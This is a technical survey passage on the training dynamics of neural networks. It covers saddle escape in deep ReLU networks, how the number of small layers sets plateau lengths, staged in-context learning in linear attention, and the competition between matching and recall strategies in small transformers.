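With several hidden layers, a unit no longer has a fixed direction to turn toward, because its input changes as the layers below it change. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, by Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, deals only with the saddle at zero, for fully connected networks without biases, but allows any number of outputs and a general differentiable loss.

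While the output is small, the loss is approximately a constant plus a term linear in the output. Multiplying all the weights by a factor c multiplies that term by c^L, where L is the number of weight matrices. This lets Bantzis and colleagues treat the direction of the whole weight vector separately from its length. If the weights start small enough, the direction settles before the length has grown much.

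A direction is an escape direction if the gradient there points straight along it. Scaled so that the squared weights add up to L, such a direction ρ satisfies

gradient = −sρ

and s is its escape speed. If the weights are a small multiple a of ρ, they keep their direction and grow according to da/dt = s a^(L−1), just like a balanced linear chain. (The paper's own formula for this growth has a wrong constant factor, which the main theorem does not use.)

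The theorem concerns the fastest escape direction. Let δ be the share of a weight matrix's squared singular values that doesn't belong to the largest one, so that δ = 0 for a matrix of rank one. In layer ℓ,

δ ≤ 8c / (√ℓ − c)

once ℓ is above c², where c depends on the data and the escape speed. The other singular values, compared with the largest, therefore shrink at least as fast as 1/ℓ^(1/4), apart from a constant. The same bound holds for the layer's activity on the training examples, and for the share of that activity that the ReLU removes. Deep layers thus become nearly linear as well as nearly rank one.

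This is because a matrix whose squared singular values add up to 1 can pass on a signal at full strength only if all the examples produce multiples of one pattern. Otherwise it weakens the signal, and these losses multiply from layer to layer, so a fast escape direction can contain only a few layers that spread the signal over several patterns. Once one layer has reduced the signal to a single nonnegative pattern, the layers after it keep it that way.

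### A first layer of rank two

In linear networks, every layer has rank one on the first escape. A small example in the paper shows that ReLU networks can escape faster with a more complex first layer. Eight points are evenly spaced on a circle, and their targets alternate between 1 and −1. For a network with three weight matrices, the escape speed is the sum over the eight points of each point's target times the network's output.

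If every layer has rank one, the network behaves like one ReLU unit. It is fastest when it points at one of the points with target −1. Its activity is then 1 at that point and 0.707 at each of the two neighbouring points, so its speed is 2 × 0.707 − 1 = 0.414. With four units in the first layer, pointing in four perpendicular directions, a unit in the second layer can respond only to two opposite points with target 1. Its output is ¼ at each of them, which gives a speed of 0.5.

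In simulations that held the total size of the weights fixed, gradient descent often found such faster directions, and did so more often in wider networks. The theorem does not guarantee this, because it only describes the fastest direction, which can be computationally intractable to find even with one hidden layer.

The constant in the bound is also large. If the escape speed is half the maximum allowed by the sizes of the inputs and the loss gradient, c is about 2.4, and the bound on δ falls below 1 only after about 450 layers. For the eight points on the circle, getting the bound below 1 would take about 115,000 layers if the speed stayed at 0.5. The theorem explains why deeper layers should be simpler, but it gives no numerical constraint on networks of ordinary depth.

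The experiments are more encouraging. In a network with six weight matrices trained on handwritten digits, after the first drop in the loss, one singular value stood out from the rest in every layer, most clearly in the last three. A second stood out towards the end of training. The plateaus were more distinct with six matrices than with four.

Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that a network's bottleneck rank is one after the first escape and rises from saddle to saddle. The bottleneck rank is the smallest number of values through which a network could pass all its information about the input and still compute its function. A proof would first have to show that the nearly rank-one layers stay nearly rank one until the second saddle. In linear networks an exact balance between the layers ensures this, but ReLU networks have only a weaker form of balance.

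### The number of small layers sets the delay

In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese prove a theorem about how long the first plateau lasts when the hidden units are smooth, such as tanh. They initialize the first r weight matrices at a small size ε and the others at a size of order 1. The network can have any depth but has one output, and it trains by gradient flow on squared error.

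Let Γ be the length of the input-output correlation, which is a single row of numbers when there is one output. If the other quantities stay fixed and ε shrinks, the time to escape grows in proportion to

1/Γ for r = 1

ln(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2

1/(Γ ε^(r−2)) for r = 3 or more

For r of 2 or more, these are the plateau laws of linear chains, with the number of small matrices in place of the total depth. In a linear chain with Γ = 1, whose large weights multiply to 1 and barely move, a small weight takes these times to grow from ε to 0.2:

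| Small matrices, r | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 95 | 995 |
| 4 | About 5,000 | About 500,000 |

A chain of twenty matrices with two small ones therefore escapes on the timescale of a chain of two.

An experiment with skip connections by Zhang and colleagues fits this. They added a connection around the middle two matrices in a network of four small matrices. The network then learned much like one with two matrices, because the bypassed matrices could stay near zero. ReLU networks behaved similarly.

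To extend the calculation to nonlinear networks, Rawal and DeWeese needed a substitute for the rule that the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers stays constant. They proved that for a unit with activity σ(z), this difference changes at a rate that depends on

zσ′(z) − σ(z)

where σ′ is the slope. For a linear unit it is zero. For tanh it is about −⅔z³, so at z = 0.1 it is only 0.0007, compared with an activity of 0.1. Most of the proof consists of showing that these small violations do not add up to anything important before the network escapes.

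The theorem assumes that the network's initial output correlates positively with the linear part of the target. Reversing the sign of every weight in the last matrix reverses the sign of this correlation, so random initial weights drawn from a distribution symmetric about zero fail the condition at least half the time. Jacot and colleagues' result for deep linear networks had a similar gap.

"Escape" here means only the moment when the small layers reach a fixed size that is still small, as in the table. The visible drop in error comes later, because with four small layers at 0.2, the output has reached only about 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 of the scale it would have with those layers at full size.

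In simulations with r from 1 to 6, Rawal and DeWeese set one constant for each r using the smallest ε. The formula then closely predicted the escape times at the other starting sizes. They also used images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 as inputs, with targets that included the image labels. They set the constant from one measurement on MNIST, and the formula predicted the remaining times on both datasets. The predictions still held with finite steps and with stochastic gradient descent.

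### Several features, one departure

The target in this theorem can contain several nonlinear features, such as 3 tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂). Rawal and DeWeese proved that the network leaves the first saddle only once, rather than learning the larger feature first and the smaller one after another plateau. As the small layers grow, the network's correlations with the two features grow together, in a ratio of about 3 to 1 if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

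This doesn't contradict the ordering of modes, because a linear network with one output would do the same. Apart from a constant factor, the input-output correlation here is the single row (3, 1). It has one mode, with a strength of √10, about 3.16, and learning that mode raises both weights together. If the two features instead had an output each, the correlation matrix would be

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
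| Output 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0 | 1 |

and a linear network would have two modes, with strengths 3 and 1, to learn one after the other.

Features can also partly cancel each other if they depend on nearly opposite directions in the input. For two equally large features whose directions are at right angles, Γ is 1.41 times its value for one feature. At 170 degrees apart, Γ is only 0.17 times that value, and the network takes about eight times as long to escape as it does at right angles. In 18 simulated conditions, predictions based on Γ were off by 0.8 per cent on average, while predictions that ignored the angles and used only the sizes of the features were off by 38 to 49 per cent.

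In the extreme case, Γ is zero and the theorem does not apply. This happens with exclusive-or, because neither bit correlates with the target. In Abbe and colleagues' terms, the theorem requires the target to contain at least one degree-one term, so that the first stage has a leap of 1.

The theorem also stops applying before the network has learned what is nonlinear about the features. After the first escape, the network has grown along one direction, but other directions in the same layers may still be close to zero. Rawal and DeWeese point out that the features might therefore separate at later plateaus. They leave open both that question and the case of several outputs, where the delay from small layers and the ordering of modes could occur together.

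## Attention layers and in-context learning

A transformer reads a sequence of items, such as words, and its attention layers combine information from different positions. Trained weight matrices produce three vectors for each position: a query, a key and a value. To compute the output at one position, the layer scores every position by taking the dot product of its key with the first position's query, then sums all the values, weighted by these scores. Standard attention first applies softmax to the scores, which makes them positive and scales them to add up to 1. Several sets of these matrices, called heads, work in parallel, and the layer adds their outputs. A trained transformer can often solve a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This ability, called in-context learning, often appears suddenly during training.

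### Linear attention as a linear network

In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a single attention layer without softmax on a simple in-context task. Each prompt contains N inputs with their targets, and a final input x_q whose target the model must predict. The targets follow a linear rule, y = w·x. Each prompt has a new random w, so the model cannot memorize w and must infer it from the examples.

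In one head, let the matrices K and Q produce the keys and queries. The score between x_q and example n is x_nᵀKᵀQx_q, and the value is vy_n, where v is a single trained number. Averaging value times score over the examples gives the head's output:

v βᵀKᵀQx_q, where β = average of y_n x_n

(The weight matrices have other entries that could contribute, but on this task they stay at zero if they start there.)

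Theoretical papers often merge the key and query weights by replacing KᵀQ with one trained matrix U. The output is then a sum of terms v × U_jk × β_j x_k, where x_k is the kth number in x_q. This is exactly a linear network with one hidden layer, where the inputs are the products β_j x_k, the hidden units are the heads, and the two layers of weights are the entries of U and the numbers v. The model is still nonlinear in the prompt, because each input multiplies three numbers from the prompt.

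### Why merged weights give one drop

The equivalent network has one output, so its input-output correlation matrix has a single row and therefore only one mode. When training starts from small weights, the loss has one plateau and then one drop.

If each input consists of n uncorrelated numbers with variance 1, the mode has strength √n and input variance 1 + (1 + n)/N, and it follows the usual sigmoid. For n = 4 and N = 31, the strength is 2 and the input variance is 1.16. From a starting strength of 0.001, the network has half learned the task at time 1.9τ.

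When some directions of the input vary more than others, no formula for the full curve is known, but the error still drops only once. U has to turn while the error falls, as in other linear networks without whitened inputs, and here it turns toward the directions with small variance. Learning these directions does not add a separate plateau, because they use the same v, which has already grown. Merging two inputs early avoided a second plateau for the same reason.

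### Why separate weights give several

Practical transformers train K and Q separately. In the simplest version, each head has one key vector k and one query vector q, and its output is

v (k·β)(q·x_q)

Three trained weights now multiply each other, as in a linear chain with three matrices. Suppose that a head lines up with a direction in which the inputs have variance λ, and that v, k and q all have size a. Then

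τ da/dt = a² (λ² − cλ³a³)

where c is 1 + (1 + T/λ)/N and T is the total variance of the inputs. This is the equation of the three-matrix chain, with a mode strength of λ² and an input variance of cλ³. The strength contains λ twice because the direction's variance affects both x_q and the examples summarized in β.

A head with one key and one query can handle only one direction. Once it has learned that direction, the next one needs another head, whose three weights are all still close to zero. The model is therefore at a saddle again. For inputs with four directions and 31 examples per prompt, the theory gives these values:

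| Variance of direction, λ | Strength, λ² | Learning time from equal starting weights, relative to the first | Error once learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 1.8 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 4 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 16 | 0.14 |

The error starts at 1. In six simulated runs with these variances, Zhang and colleagues saw four drops, with plateaus at the predicted errors. The timing of the later drops varied more from run to run because each depends on how much the remaining heads grew in the earlier stages.

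### What the model can do after each drop

Suppose each input has two numbers, the first more variable than the second, and the prompts are long. For a prompt with w = (2, −1) and x_q = (1, 3), the correct answer is −1. Before the first drop, the model outputs 0. Between the first and second drops, it uses only the first direction and outputs 2. After the second drop, it outputs −1.

Between drops in the loss, the model performs principal component regression, which fits a linear rule using only the directions in which the data vary most. Each drop adds one direction, so if training stops early, the model still has a usable but cruder method for every new prompt.

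The final method approximates ordinary linear regression. Regression corrects for the correlations among the inputs in each prompt, and with 31 noiseless examples it would find w exactly. Linear attention instead applies one fixed correction, learned from the average over all prompts, which leaves the error of 0.14. Longer prompts reduce this error because their correlations are closer to the average.

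### Larger heads skip plateaus

Real attention heads have many key and query dimensions. The linear model represents these with R pairs of key and query vectors per head, all multiplied by the same v. With eight input directions, the error had eight clear plateaus at R = 1, four at R = 2 and two at R = 4.

The plateau laws for small layers explain this. Three small weights must grow to form a new head, but only two to form a new pair in an existing head. If the small weights start at 0.01 and the existing v is close to 1, they take about 99 units of time to reach size 1 in the new head and 4.6 in the new pair, where a unit is τ divided by the direction's strength. So learning slows visibly only when the model has to learn another head.

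### How far the exact case reaches

The equivalence with linear networks is exact, and so is the list of points where the gradient is zero. With four directions, the version with separate weights has 16 such points, one for each subset of directions it could have learned. Training from small weights visits only five of them. The predicted order depends partly on the assumption that one head at a time grows exactly along the next direction while the others stay fixed. This is a good approximation, since the simulated weights closely followed the resulting equation. For softmax attention, Zhang and colleagues have only simulations, which again showed one drop in the loss with merged weights and several with separate weights.

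The stages also depend on the optimizer. Dragutinović and colleagues found that spectral gradient descent, their simplified version of Muon, learns all heads of linear attention at the same time. In their calculation, they stacked the key vectors of all heads into one matrix. This changes the path of spectral descent, but a simulation without stacking gave the same result.

When other layers train alongside attention, the attention weights may grow later. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses a model in which two other weight matrices leave the saddle at zero first, after a time proportional to ln(1/ε) for starting weights of size ε. The key and query matrices stay at size ε throughout this stage. The gradient for these matrices is zero when all the weights are zero, so they cannot grow until the other matrices have grown.

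Zhang and colleagues also chose a task that a model cannot solve by memorizing. When they used the same w in some of the training prompts, the model partly memorized it, and the zero entries that simplify the equations no longer stayed at zero. With most real training data, memorizing and using the prompt both help the model.

### Two strategies in a small transformer

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied a transformer that could label an image either by using the labels in the prompt or by remembering the label from training. It had two softmax attention layers with eight heads each and no other hidden layers. Each prompt showed two images of handwritten characters with their labels, then a third image to label. One of the first two images always came from the same class as the third. There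 were 12,800 classes with 20 images each, and each class kept its label throughout training.

One way to solve the task is to find the matching image in the prompt and copy its label (matching). Another is to use the label learned for the class in training and pick it out of the two in the prompt (recall). Singh and colleagues call recall "context-constrained in-weights learning".

Swapping the two labels in test prompts distinguishes matching from recall, because matching then gives the swapped label and recall gives the one from training. The transformer mostly used matching at first. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training prompts, after which recall became dominant and in-context learning faded. Recall still depended on the prompt, since the model almost never produced the right label when the prompt did not include it.

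### One layer shared, one layer contested

In both strategies, the second layer's heads attend to one of the two labels and copy it to the output. The strategies differ in the first layer. During matching, some first-layer heads let each label attend to the image before it, so the second layer can attend to the label that follows a matching image. (A second-layer head used this way is called an induction head.) During recall, the labels attend to themselves instead.

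Singh and colleagues checked this by swapping weights between saved versions of the model. Versions saved after the initial plateau behaved almost the same when given the final second layer. When the researchers froze the first layer partway through training, the switch from matching to recall stopped at that point.

Sharing the second layer helps matching to emerge. On prompts with randomly reassigned labels, where only matching works, a new transformer stayed on a long plateau, but it learned quickly if it was given the second layer of a model that had ended up using recall. In a stricter test, the second layer came from a model trained on data that only recall could solve. That layer helped if it was taken after roughly 10 to 32 million prompts, but not earlier or later. Presumably the layer had not learned to copy labels before then, and had become too specialized afterwards.

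Matching also has to come before recall. Once a model had fully learned recall, further training on the original task did not produce matching. With only 1,600 classes and five images of each, matching never emerged, probably because the model learned recall too quickly with so few classes.

### A minimal model with four vectors

To reproduce this history, Singh and colleagues wrote down a loss for four trained vectors a, b, c and d:

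(E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α|a|²|d|²

E₁ represents the error of matching and is the squared difference between all the products of entries of a, b and c and their target values. E₂ represents the error of recall and is defined the same way for d, b and c. The simulations also divide each squared term by its number of entries. The shared vectors b and c represent the second layer, while a and d represent the two uses of the first. The last term penalizes having both a and d, and μ is the error that remains even when matching works perfectly.

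In the simulations, a, b and c had 20 entries each and d had 160, which made d slower to learn. Both μ and α were 0.1. The vector a approached its target first, and E₁ dropped. Because μ is above zero, growing d still lowered the loss. The gradient that holds a near its target is proportional to E₂, so it shrank as d improved, and the penalty then pushed a back to zero.

The fit is qualitative, with the vector sizes and constants chosen to reproduce a known pattern. Across 12 random starts, the curves mostly had the same shape, though some runs never left the first plateau. However, E₂ unexpectedly rose slightly in the model just as E₁ finished falling, and Singh and colleagues found a similar bump when they looked again at the transformer's test curves.

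More usefully, the model suggested a new experiment. If μ is zero, the faster strategy has no remaining disadvantage and should last. In the original task, matching has to recognize two different images of the same character, which might explain its remaining error. Singh and colleagues therefore made the matching image identical to the one to be labelled. Matching then persisted to the end of training, both in the small transformer and in one with 12 layers. (In the larger one, matching had only begun to fade on the original data, so that comparison is less complete.)

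### How much of this is a neural race

Singh and colleagues compare their account with the 2022 neural race paper, where the pathway that learns fastest also tends to dominate. The shared layer also resembles the one in the routing task, since weights that serve several purposes receive training from all of them.

The mathematics of the four-vector model is only analogous to that of the neural race. In a gated linear network, the pathways' outputs add up, so all the pathways learn from the same remaining error, and the race equations follow from the architecture. The four-vector model multiplies two errors and adds a penalty because this gives the right behaviour, and no one has derived it from the transformer's equations. Its sharing is also fixed in advance, whereas the transformer had to develop it.

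The outcome also differs, because the early winner disappears here, whereas the winner of a linear race under gradient flow keeps its lead. The race explains why a fast strategy can come first, but the slower strategy takes over only if there is also an error that it alone can remove and a conflict over the first layer.

### The order in which language models learn

Large language models also learn in a regular order, as the measurements of word statistics and simple tasks at the start showed. In 2024, Rende and colleagues' *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* described how transformers learn simpler statistics of their data before more complex ones. More recent studies add detail about model size and how skills build on each other.

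Michaelov and colleagues found that smaller models end up nearly as good as larger ones at following long word sequences, but their predictions stay closer to the frequencies of single words. Even late in training, models give common words too much probability.

Liu and colleagues built 38 of their 91 tasks by chaining simpler ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then into capitals. The combined tasks usually emerged after their parts, which is what one would expect if the model solves them step by step. (The nine models they list form 36 pairs, so the 45 pairs they report for the learning order are unexplained.)

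They also predicted the learning curves of combined tasks that they had left out, using the curves of tasks with similar internal representations. The predictions accounted for 68 to 84 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. Because the method needs the other tasks' scores from the same training run, it cannot make predictions before training. It also does not explain why the model learns one task before another.

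Researchers identified other stages by examining a finished training run. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists five for a small model: common word pairs, longer patterns, heads that attend to the previous word, induction heads, and a fifth whose main change nobody has identified. A theory that predicted these stages would also have to explain that change.

Artificial languages allow firmer tests because the experimenter knows all the rules. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026), transformers first treated all the members of a broad category alike, and so accepted sequences that had never occurred in training. They learned the finer categories later. The linear network that learned about animals before it could tell a canary from a salmon followed the same order, but the transformer study observed this order and did not calculate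 it from mode strengths.

*Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) comes closer to the exact cases. Its transformer learned to predict the last symbol of sentences from an artificial grammar, and its error fell in stages. At the first plateau, the error matched the value calculated for a predictor that uses only the statistics of three-symbol sequences. Such a predictor cannot distinguish a three-symbol unit of the grammar from the same symbols appearing together by chance. The grammar therefore determines the height of this plateau, whereas in linear attention the training equations also predict which plateau comes next and roughly how long it lasts.
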